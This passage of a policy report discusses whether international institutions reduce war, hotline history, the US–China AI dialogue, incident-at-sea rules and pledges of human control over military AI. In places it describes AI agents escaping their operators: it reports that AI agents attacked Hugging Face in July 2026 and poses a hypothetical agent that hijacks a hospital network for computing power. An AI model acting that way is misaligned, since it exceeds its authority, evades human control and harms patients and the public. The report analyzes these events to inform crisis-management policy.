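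Their example of how this works is the war that El Salvador began in July 1969 by invading Honduras. Four days later, a committee of the Organization of American States (OAS) recommended a ceasefire and told El Salvador to withdraw within 72 hours. El Salvador kept advancing in some areas. At the end of the month, OAS foreign ministers considered a resolution to name El Salvador the aggressor and impose sanctions on its coffee exports. Salvadoran troops began to withdraw in early August.

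The threat worked on El Salvador, a small country that depended on selling coffee to other members. No organization has comparable power over the United States or China, and both can veto action by the UN Security Council. If organizations shorten disputes mainly by threatening penalties, as the El Salvador case suggests, they should have the least effect on disputes between the most powerful countries.

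Making disputes shorter could encourage governments to start them, because smaller expected losses from war leave less room for a peaceful deal. In the bargaining example where state A would win with probability 0.6, the range of acceptable deals ran from 0.5 to 0.7. If both sides expect an organization to stop the war early and halve their losses, the range shrinks to between 0.55 and 0.65. Shannon and colleagues suggest that leaders might take more risks because they expect an organization to rescue them, but their data do not show whether leaders do.

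#### Regular meetings and economic cooperation

Other research looks at regional trade and economic organizations. In *Designing for Peace*, Haftel (2007) objected to treating all such organizations alike and collected data on how they differed during the 1980s and 1990s. He compared regions instead of pairs of states and found less conflict where members cooperated on a wide range of economic issues and where high-level officials met regularly. This remained true after he controlled for other explanations and tried to account for the possibility that peaceful regions build better organizations.

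Haftel argues that frequent contact teaches governments what their neighbors want and how strongly they want it. A government then has less reason to test a rival's resolve with a threat. Regular meetings are one of the few features of these organizations that a US–China dialogue on AI could easily copy. But the regional officials had much shared business to discuss, and their governments stood to lose trade if relations broke down. A dialogue only about AI would offer fewer chances to trade concessions.

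*Sown for peace?*, a doctoral dissertation from Vanderbilt University, suggests that different organizations matter at different stages of a conflict. It finds that worldwide economic bodies are especially good at keeping pairs of states out of disputes, that regional military, political and economic bodies make existing disputes less likely to turn into war, and that regional political bodies shorten disputes. Unlike Shannon and colleagues, it also finds that shared memberships in general reduce the chance of a dispute. Differences between older and newer methods of sorting organizations therefore don't fully explain the disagreement.

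Two other studies question the practice of studying each pair of states separately. *IGO membership, network convergence, and credible signaling in militarized disputes* measures how far two states belong to the same organizations as the other states that matter to them, because an organization ties both states to third parties as well. *Power Positions* argues that memberships give some states more prestige and influence than others, which shapes who comes into conflict with whom. For example, a club of American allies that sets AI rules might improve relations among its members while making China feel more isolated, and a count of memberships shared by pairs within the club would miss that effect.

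### Why peaceful states may only appear to benefit

States choose which organizations to join, and that choice can make a useless organization look effective. Suppose 100 pairs of states are friendly and have a 2 percent chance of a dispute each year, while another 100 pairs are hostile and have a 10 percent chance. An organization that has no effect on disputes attracts 80 of the friendly pairs and 20 of the hostile ones. Its member pairs have an average risk of 3.6 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for the pairs outside it. Membership appears to cut the risk by more than half, even though it didn't change the risk for any pair.

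If researchers could measure friendliness between countries, they could solve this problem by comparing friendly members with friendly non-members. Instead, they use substitutes such as alliances, democracy and trade, which help but are closely related to membership. In Russett and colleagues' data, the correlation between shared organizations and democracy was 0.52, on a scale where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together. A correlation that high makes it difficult to tell statistically which of the two is responsible for peace.

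Conflict also affects membership. Russett and colleagues found that a pair of countries that had a dispute shared about two fewer organizations the following year than expected. They interpret this as a virtuous circle in which organizations promote peace and peace promotes membership. This is plausible, but their data do not show how strong each effect is. The three methods they tried for estimating both effects together gave inconsistent answers. Counting memberships a year before the dispute only partly solves this problem, because two governments may join an organization one year and remain at peace the next because they were already on good terms.

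Before 1971, the United States and the People's Republic of China belonged to none of the same international organizations. The People's Republic took China's seat at the United Nations that year, when President Nixon was already trying to improve relations. The number of shared memberships then grew while the danger of war declined, but Nixon and Mao's decision to seek better relations could explain both.

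Selection also affects who gets power inside an organization. The UN General Assembly elects ten of the Security Council's fifteen members to temporary seats. *UN Security Council membership* (2023) reports that elected members start fewer conflicts and are attacked less often. One explanation is that major powers pay more attention to these states and protect them. But the study also argues that the General Assembly and the major powers prefer peaceful countries for these seats, which would produce at least part of this pattern.

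In other cases, selection makes organizations look worse than they are. Governments sometimes build institutions because they expect trouble. *Trade, Conflicts, and Political Integration* finds that countries with more disputes are more likely to form deep trade agreements, such as customs unions and common markets. Organizations also tend to intervene in crises that are already likely to get worse, so comparing crises with and without intervention could make intervention appear to cause escalation even if it helps.

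Researchers therefore cannot assume that the true effect is smaller than the published one. For AI, whether an estimate was too high or too low would depend on why governments created the institution. Studies would probably overstate the benefit of a body formed by close partners and could understate the benefit of a channel set up by frightened rivals.

### Major powers are a special case

Evidence on major powers alone is less encouraging. Chan (2005), in *Discerning the Causal Relationships Between Great Powers' Membership in Intergovernmental Organizations*, studied eight states that were great powers at some point. He examined each state individually, rather than in pairs, to see whether it started fewer disputes when it belonged to more organizations. Memberships did not discourage these states from starting disputes, with Italy as a partial exception. More often, disputes increased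 after memberships increased.

A government that becomes more active abroad joins more organizations, but it also acquires more interests to defend and finds more reasons to quarrel, so Chan's results don't show that joining organizations makes a state aggressive. He also counted all the disputes that a state started, including those with states outside its organizations, so a major power could have become more peaceful toward fellow members while threatening others more often. Still, his results count against the simple idea that drawing a major power into more organizations will restrain it.

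Shannon and colleagues estimate that pairs of major powers are more likely to enter a dispute than other pairs of states, but that their disputes end sooner. The share lasting at least 100 days is about 12 percentage points lower. Nuclear weapons may be part of the reason, since they give both sides a strong motive to stop before a confrontation gets out of control. If so, an international organization can do less to shorten these disputes, because they would end quickly without it.

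Shannon and colleagues count only 21 wars between states from 1950 to 2000, using the common threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. Most of the disputes they studied caused no deaths, and an organization that helps governments settle a dispute over fishing boats may not help them in a crisis over Taiwan.

With so few cases, a single pair of states can change the result. Between 1992 and 2000, disputes between two democracies lasted 155 days on average, compared with 128 days for all other pairs. Without Greece and Turkey, the democratic average was 130 days. Both countries were members of NATO, so even one of the strongest security organizations did not prevent repeated disputes between them.

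Nuclear-armed major powers have fought almost no wars with each other, so there is very little data to analyze. The United States has not fought an open war with the Soviet Union or Russia in the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. If the risk of such a war were 1 percent a year, the chance of 77 peaceful years would be about 46 percent (0.99^77). If an institution reduced that yearly risk by 23 percent, the amount Russett and colleagues found for ordinary disputes, the chance would rise to about 55 percent. Because these two chances are so close, the long peace is very little evidence of whether an institution helped.

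An effect of that size would still be valuable, because it would reduce the chance of at least one war during those 77 years from about 54 to 45 percent. But an institution could provide an important benefit, or make war slightly more likely, without leaving enough evidence to detect either effect.

### What carries over to AI bodies

The older studies provide the least evidence about the AI institution most directly concerned with war, the US–China incident channel. Russett and colleagues define an international organization as a lasting body with a secretariat, regular meetings and usually at least three member states. They excluded purely bilateral organizations, so they would not have counted the channel. An international agency that certified national AI regulators would qualify, but it would add only one to the number of organizations the United States and China share.

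The organizations with the strongest results also differ greatly from current AI bodies. NATO and the European Union have large permanent staffs and members that cooperate on many subjects, and they had decades to develop their procedures. Of the five bodies that Shannon and colleagues credit with supplying information, only the United Nations includes both the United States and China. Both have been members since 1971, so researchers can learn little about its effect on them by comparing years with and without shared membership.

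Two findings may still be useful to people designing AI institutions. Haftel's work supports holding regular meetings of senior officials rather than occasional summits, and the results on duration support creating bodies that can help end a confrontation after it has started. Neither finding comes from rivalry between nuclear powers, so they are no more than reasonable starting points. The statistics on membership leave out hotlines, so evidence about emergency communication between nuclear powers has to come mainly from histories of particular crises.

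## Crisis channels and incident warnings

A crisis channel addresses only the private information that a government wants its rival to have, such as what caused an event or why its forces are moving. Even an honest warning sent over a working line fails if officials on the other side won't answer.

### The Washington–Moscow record

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters to President Kennedy took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full. Two days later Khrushchev had Moscow radio broadcast his decision to withdraw the missiles, because the diplomatic route was too slow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. It carried typed text instead of speech, which gave each side time to translate messages and think about them.

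Washington and Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbors. They exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and killed 34 of its crew. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft toward the ship, which Soviet observers could have taken for the start of an American attack on Egypt. He told Premier Alexei Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed the message to Egypt's president. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped advancing into Syria, and Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

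The *Liberty* message shows what a channel can do when one leader knows something the other does not and both want to avoid a clash. Johnson knew why the aircraft were flying, and Kosygin did not. Soviet commanders might have waited even without the message, so the hotline may not have been what prevented a clash. Leaders used it again during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, during the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbors, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

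In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, with staff on duty around the clock. They handle messages too routine for a president. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each side announces launches of its long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead. The notices follow a fixed format, and the recipient can check them against its own radar. Under the New START nuclear arms treaty alone, the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. Vladimir Putin then suspended Russia's participation, and Moscow stopped sending the notices the treaty required, although the equipment still worked and Russia promised to keep announcing missile launches.

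The closest precedent for an AI channel dates from 2013, when Washington and Moscow agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for warnings about cyber incidents as well. President Obama reportedly used the channel in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the US election. Moscow has always denied interfering. The centers could deliver an accusation quickly, but they gave neither government a way to verify it.

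### Calls that Beijing did not take

The United States and China have had more trouble reaching each other. On April 1, 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island with 24 people aboard. Chinese officials didn't answer calls from American diplomats, and about twelve hours passed before the US ambassador met a senior foreign ministry official. China held the crew for eleven days.

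The American and Chinese defense ministries set up a secure telephone link in 2008. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon on February 4, 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. China's defense ministry said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

In 2001 a slow bureaucracy may have been part of the problem, since Chinese officers had little freedom to speak before the leadership settled on a position. In 2023 Beijing openly refused to talk. Chinese officials have long objected that rules for safe encounters make it less risky for American forces to operate close to China's coast. On that view, leaving a call unanswered is useful because it keeps the other side worried about what might happen next, and better equipment cannot change that.

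Beijing has also cut contact to punish Washington. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, China suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then US House speaker, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore the hotline, but they rarely used it afterward.

Military contacts between China and the United States improved in 2026. A working group on crisis communication and prevention met in Washington on November 2 and 3, its fourth meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Later that month, officers from the two countries met in Shanghai to review the rules their ships and aircraft follow when they come close to one another. General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait, had met Admiral Samuel Paparo,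 the American commander in the Pacific, in Canada around the end of the summer.

A written agreement has been harder to reach. After the September summit in Washington, Beijing announced that the two sides would speed up work on a memorandum on crisis communication and complete it. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), progress has been slow because American officials disagree among themselves. Meetings in a calm year are also weak evidence that the two sides would keep talking in a crisis, since China took part in regular military talks before August 2022 and canceled several of them when relations worsened.

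### What has to work for an AI warning to arrive

Someone must notice an AI accident before anyone can warn others about it, and that will usually be a company. OpenAI took a week after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to identify its own agents as the likely source. A company may also hesitate to report because it fears lawsuits, lost customers or a government order to stop its work. A useful reporting rule would therefore require early notice even when the facts are incomplete, and let the company correct it later without penalty.

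The government must then decide whether the event is serious enough to tell a rival. Important alerts will be lost among routine hacking reports if the threshold is too low, and officials can always find a reason to wait if it is too vague. In April 1986, the Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl nuclear accident two days after the explosion, and only after a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. A convention adopted that September requires governments to report nuclear accidents that could release dangerous radiation across a border.

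The World Health Organization's rules on epidemics offer a more detailed model. A government assesses whether an outbreak is serious, is unusual, could spread across borders or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, it must notify the organization within 24 hours. Governments could use similar questions to decide when to report an AI incident: has a system escaped its operator's control, has it reached computers abroad, is it still running, and could another government mistake its actions for an attack? The last question matters most for war, so a harmless intrusion into a missile base may need a faster warning than an expensive one at a bank.

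The warning also needs a named office with authority to send it and staff on duty at night. If five ministries must approve the text, the warning may arrive after the other side has responded to the incident. The office needs technical staff too, because the other government will probably ask first how to stop the system.

Next, the recipient has to know that the message is real. Software can now imitate an official's voice convincingly, so a telephone call from a stranger proves little. An encrypted text link with keys exchanged in advance can establish that the message came from the other government, but not that its contents are true. For that, the sender must include details the recipient can compare with its own records, such as the addresses of the servers involved and the times of the intrusion.

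The recipient should acknowledge the message at once, even if it has nothing else to say yet. Without an acknowledgment, the sender cannot tell whether the other side is investigating, ignoring the warning or preparing to retaliate. Johnson at least knew from Kosygin's brief reply about the *Liberty* that Moscow had read his explanation.

Finally, the warning must reach the people who might order a response. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the Russian government did not pass the notice on to its radar crews. They saw what looked like a missile, and before the rocket fell into the sea, President Boris Yeltsin had activated the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear strike.

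If a warning must pass through six steps, each of which works 90 percent of the time, and failures are independent, it gets through only 53 percent of the time (0.9^6). For it to get through 90 percent of the time, each step would have to work more than 98 percent of the time. Officials could use joint exercises with invented accidents to find the weakest steps before they need the channel.

### The US–China AI dialogue since 2024

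American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* links this difference to the two governments' aims. Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialized discussion of AI risks. The meeting did not lead to regular talks.

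Interest revived when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, he and Xi Jinping agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability." China then confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology.

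Chen (2026) reported from Beijing, in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side of the talks. Expectations were modest. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model.

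Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the first round of the AI dialogue in the United States in September. The Chinese commerce ministry described the meeting as part of the two countries' trade consultations (Yicai, *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. As the summit closed, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that it had produced no formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The two governments then published accounts that included both the line and a continuing dialogue. The White House promised another meeting by November.

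According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a November 10 speech that he hoped to use the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. They had scheduled the next round for November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan.

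Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They reached a spoken understanding on human control of military AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" for AI, although in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start.

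It is unclear whether the November round took place. Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on November 24, still described the round in a caption as due that month, and no report of the meeting had surfaced by early December. The governments may have postponed it or met without publicity.

#### Two accounts of one agreement

The two governments' statements do not fully match. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But in November the Chinese state news agency Xinhua still used "AI" in its account of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The difference in terms is harmless in itself, but it suggests that American officials claimed more agreement than Beijing had put in writing. They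 could do the same with the meaning of "incident."

Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents, but Caixin describes the September agreement as covering AI-related incidents without saying how serious they must be. It is also not obvious whose incident it would be if criminals in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American company. By mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Officials may have settled some of this in private, but an arrangement that depends on reports from companies cannot stay entirely secret.

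Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders who endorse cooperation without capable agencies behind them will get "a channel rather than a process." Those agencies would have to evaluate models and define thresholds, with the authority to follow up. High turnover among senior American officials makes this harder, because a new administration may replace the people who know their Chinese counterparts. CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complains that the Chinese government has not published a clear agenda for the dialogue and has left the United States to shape much of it.

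Holding the AI talks within the trade consultations gives them a regular schedule and two powerful chairmen, but it also exposes them to trade disputes. On November 16, eleven days before the planned round, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Beijing responded to a chip dispute by suspending the trade consultations, it could easily suspend the AI dialogue too. The two governments would do better to separate the incident channel from the dialogue and give it to duty officers who answer even during disputes, though Beijing could still order its officers not to answer.

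### A hospital network fails during a standoff

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Suppose American and Chinese warships are facing each other near a disputed reef in the South China Sea. Meanwhile, an AI agent run by a Chinese software company breaks into a hospital network in Honolulu to get more computing power and disables its patient records. Surgeons postpone operations, and ambulances have to go to other hospitals.

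The US military's Pacific headquarters is on the same island, and those hospitals might have to treat sailors wounded in a battle. By breakfast, American investigators have traced the intrusion to a data center in China. Some of the president's advisers think China is preparing to open fire.

If the company notices within three hours, it can shut the agent down and report to its government, and a Chinese duty officer can warn Washington before eight. The message lists the servers the agent used, the commands it ran and the steps needed to remove any copies, which also helps the hospital recover sooner. Technicians in Honolulu compare the list with their own records. If the two match, the president has a tested explanation other than an attack and a reason to leave the fleet's orders unchanged.

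If the company has not noticed anything, China has no warning to send. The channel can still help if its rules allow the victim to ask questions. American officials could send Beijing the server addresses and ask who controls them, which would show Chinese investigators where to look. For the first few hours, however, Beijing would honestly answer that it does not know, and a guilty government could say the same.

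The warning might also go to the wrong people. Under the current plans, the AI channel and the military's crisis memorandum are separate projects. A civilian office could receive China's explanation while an admiral near the reef was still acting on the first report of a Chinese cyberattack. Both governments would need a rule that any alert during a military standoff goes to the defense ministry and the leader's staff at the same time.

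Even if it works well, the channel only makes it less likely that the two countries fight over something neither government ordered. It would not resolve the dispute over the reef. Patients might already have died, and voters might demand a response even to an accident. A president who wanted a confrontation could ignore the explanation and use the hospital attack as a pretext.

### Warnings that are false or disbelieved

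A government that had ordered the attack on the hospital would also have reason to call it an accident, which makes a warning weaker evidence that it was one. Suppose American officials initially think an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. They also believe that China would send a warning in only 60 percent of accidents, because it would sometimes notice too late, and would falsely claim an accident in 40 percent of deliberate attacks. A warning would then raise their estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50 to 60 percent (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4)).

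Evidence that the recipient can check has a much larger effect. Suppose that China could supply matching technical records in half of all accidents, but could produce a convincing forgery in only 5 percent of deliberate attacks. Receiving such records would raise the probability that an incident was an accident from 50 percent to about 91 percent (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05)). These figures are invented, and a skilled intelligence service might succeed at forgery more often, for example by preparing the false records before the attack. The comparison still shows why the content of an alert deserves as much attention as the communication line.

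Once a channel exists, silence also becomes evidence of an attack. On the same figures, China would send nothing in 40 percent of accidents and 60 percent of attacks, so silence would lower the estimated chance that an incident was an accident from 50 to 40 percent. If China were known to report 95 percent of its accidents, silence would lower that chance to about 8 percent (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.6)). A government with a good reporting record would then look guilty if a company failed to notice its own runaway system. Both sides should therefore tell each other honestly how long they take to detect accidents, and treat early silence as only weak evidence of an attack.

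Governments have used private channels to lie. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet intelligence officer Georgi Bolshakov assured Robert Kennedy that Moscow was sending only defensive weapons to Cuba. The Kennedys stopped trusting him but kept negotiating with Moscow through the Soviet ambassador. In December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev told President Carter over the hotline that the Afghan government had invited Soviet troops in. Carter publicly accused Brezhnev of misrepresenting the facts. In both cases the deception damaged trust, but leaders kept talking because each still needed to know what the other would do.

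A false AI warning could do more immediate harm if it persuaded the recipient to lower its defenses. An attacker might ask the victim to leave an intruding AI agent running, claiming that its owner was trying to recover it, or to disconnect a network that the military needed. The safest rule is that an alert never obliges the recipient to stop defending itself. Recipients should also test any suggested repair before using it.

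Honest senders also run risks. A detailed warning may reveal how a company's best model works, which weakness the model exploited or how closely the government monitors its laboratories. The rival receiving the warning could use that information to build a better weapon, or publish it to embarrass the sender. To limit this risk, the first alert could include only what the rival needs to identify and stop the intrusion, and the sender could provide more detail if asked.

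Each side came to believe the other's missile-launch notices because it could check thousands of them against its own radar. AI companies run large hacking tests that could escape, as those of July 2026 did. Governments could announce the most dangerous tests in advance and name the servers involved, so that the other side would recognize stray activity. A record of accurate routine notices would then help officials judge a serious warning. Neither government has publicly proposed this, and both would worry about showing a rival what their laboratories were testing.

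## Agreed rules for military AI

Rules of conduct can make alarming events rarer, while a warning channel helps two governments explain such events after they happen. Suppose the pilots of two rival powers often dive at each other's ships for show. A captain who sees a bomber diving then learns almost nothing about whether an attack has begun. If both sides agree to stop the practice, a dive becomes a sign that something is wrong, and neither side has to give up any bombers.

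Suppose the captain thinks there is a 1 percent chance that an approaching bomber intends to attack, and that an attacker would dive 80 percent of the time. If peaceful pilots dive half the time, a dive raises the chance of an attack only to 1.6 percent. If an agreement cuts peaceful dives to 5 percent, a dive raises the chance of an attack to about 14 percent. The captain would then see dives on about 6 percent of approaches instead of 50 percent, and would have reason to take each one seriously.

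By the same arithmetic, a pilot who breaks the rule by mistake or out of bravado looks more like an attacker than before. Such an agreement therefore also needs a quick way to report breaches and regular meetings to discuss them.

For now, rules like these may suit AI better than limits on weapons. Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for AI arms control because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They point to confidence-building measures as another tool from the Cold War.

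### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

US Navy Secretary John Warner and Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972, after American and Soviet crews had spent much of the 1960s harassing each other. Their warships scraped hulls in the Sea of Japan in 1967, and the United States proposed talks in March 1968. Two months later, a Soviet bomber crashed while making low passes near the American carrier *Essex*, killing everyone on the plane. The Soviet Union agreed to talks in November 1970. According to McKinney (2019), in a review of David Winkler's history *Incidents at Sea*, Soviet officials apparently welcomed the negotiations because they feared that a young, inexperienced officer might set off a confrontation.

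*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) lists the rules. Ships had to stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, keep out of the way of the other side's formations and use agreed signals. Ships watching a rival had to keep a safe distance. Neither side could simulate an attack, launch objects toward a passing ship, shine lights at its bridge or perform aerobatics above it. Each side also had to announce dangerous activities, normally three to five days in advance. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to nonmilitary ships. The agreement did not directly affect the size or weapons of either force, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

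Moscow wanted the agreement to specify exact distances, but Washington refused. The two sides were still arguing about it 45 years later, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article by Moss, a researcher at the US Naval War College. A fixed distance would make a breach easier to prove, while the general wording left more to a captain's judgment.

Each navy reported breaches through its attaché in the other's capital, and senior officers met in private once a year to review the complaints. According to another article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a Soviet admiral admitted at a meeting in the mid-1980s that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and said the man would be punished.

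The reviews continued when relations got worse. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained of repeated violations around the *Harlan County*, an American ship observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that a legal adviser objected that the meeting was the proper place to seek redress. The American delegation went to Moscow and raised the complaints there.

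The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when Soviet ships harassed American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage of a Korean airliner that the Soviet Union had shot down. The United States protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped, according to an American admiral quoted in *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016). Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that the Americans, too, had responded to concerns from Soviet officers, by changing how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

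#### How much credit the agreement deserves

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. He takes the figures from a 2009 article by the retired American admiral Eric McVadon and does not explain what counted as an incident. He also partly credits the agreement for the absence of serious incidents during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean.

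But other things had changed by 1972. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) identifies three conditions behind the agreement: fear that an incident could escalate, increasingly similar surveillance on the two sides, and improving relations. Any of these might have made captains more careful even without an agreement. The two governments also signed after several unusually bad years, so some improvement was likely anyway.

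The 1980s provide better evidence, because relations deteriorated while the agreement stayed in place. Keohane and Martin recommend this kind of comparison. If good relations alone had kept the ships apart, harassment should have returned to its old level. But in 1985 Lehman still described incidents as "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement, or the habits it created, probably had some effect of its own.

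However, nearly all the testimony comes from American officials, and McKinney criticizes Winkler's book for using almost no Russian sources. One American delegate thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because direct dealings with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. If the Soviet navy complied for prestige, the same rules might be less effective in another rivalry.

A review meeting helped the American and Soviet navies deal with a dispute that their rules did not cover, since the rules applied only on the high seas. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships that were asserting a right of passage close to the Crimean coast. At that summer's review, the leading American admiral agreed with his Soviet counterpart that such operations were needlessly provocative, and he later recommended that the US navy back off. In 1989 Moscow acknowledged the right of passage,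 and Washington accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right so provocatively.

A government can also break the rules on purpose. In April 2016, with the agreement still in force, Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic Sea.

### Why similar rules have worked less well with China

The United States and China agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on maritime safety. Redden and Saunders note that the accord lacked the detailed rules of its 1972 predecessor. The two defense ministries supplied much of the missing detail in 2014 with rules for ships, including a ban on simulated attacks, and in 2015 with rules for aircraft. Confrontations continued after that, such as in October 2023, when a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American B-52 bomber.

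Vague wording is therefore unlikely to be the main problem. Redden and Saunders concluded in 2012 that China's motives mattered more than gaps in the rules. The incidents they studied took place in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast where it has special rights over fishing and other resources. China considers American military surveillance there hostile and illegal, while the United States considers it lawful. China harasses the ships and planes to make the surveillance riskier and more expensive. An American captain learns little from such a breach because he already knows that China objects to his presence.

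Chinese leaders also saw the danger of escalation as limited and manageable, so they did not share the fear that had helped persuade Soviet officials to negotiate.

Some of the vessels involved did not belong to a navy. Chinese civilian agencies carried out most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships, directed by government vessels, stopped in front of the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*, forcing it to make an emergency stop. Pedrozo, who opposes a US–China version of the 1972 agreement, points out that rules between navies would not bind such ships. Rules for military AI would have a similar gap if a government could get around them by using a commercial drone or a private company's software.

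The U.S. Naval Institute article on China identifies two more weaknesses. Leaders are now likely to hear of the other side's unsafe maneuvers through social media, which makes it hard for an admiral to admit fault quietly. Also, Warner and Gorshkov signed on behalf of their national leaders, but the agreements with China are only between defense ministries, which may make it easier for Beijing to break off contact, as it did in 2022.

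### Promises of human control

When President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Connecticut Public's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had not made that statement before. Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the statement.

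The Lima promise is narrow because it leaves both countries free to use AI to detect an attack or recommend a response. The Los Angeles Times later described it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would have been a much larger commitment. American policy since 2022 had also gone further than the Lima wording, requiring a human in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

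AI's role in informing that decision matters because a person can be formally in control and still have no real choice. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. He had a reason to doubt the system and the freedom to act on that doubt. A leader who has only a few minutes, and sees only evidence that software has already sorted, may have neither, yet a nuclear launch in those circumstances would still comply with the Lima statement.

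Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue, but told the Los Angeles Times that the team did not seem particularly interested. The two governments announced no joint procedure for carrying out the promise.

#### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding between Trump and Xi. His remarks to CNBC, reported by The Straits Times, contain at least three versions of it: that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

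These three rules differ in scope. Under the broadest, software that detects an incoming missile would need a person's approval before firing an interceptor. Under the other two it probably would not, since firing one interceptor is hardly a major operation. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, which could refer to civilian systems as easily as to weapons.

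Trump and Xi did put other promises in writing in Shenzhen. They and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The lack of a written text on military AI may mean that Beijing agreed to less than Bessent described, or only that officials had not finished the wording.

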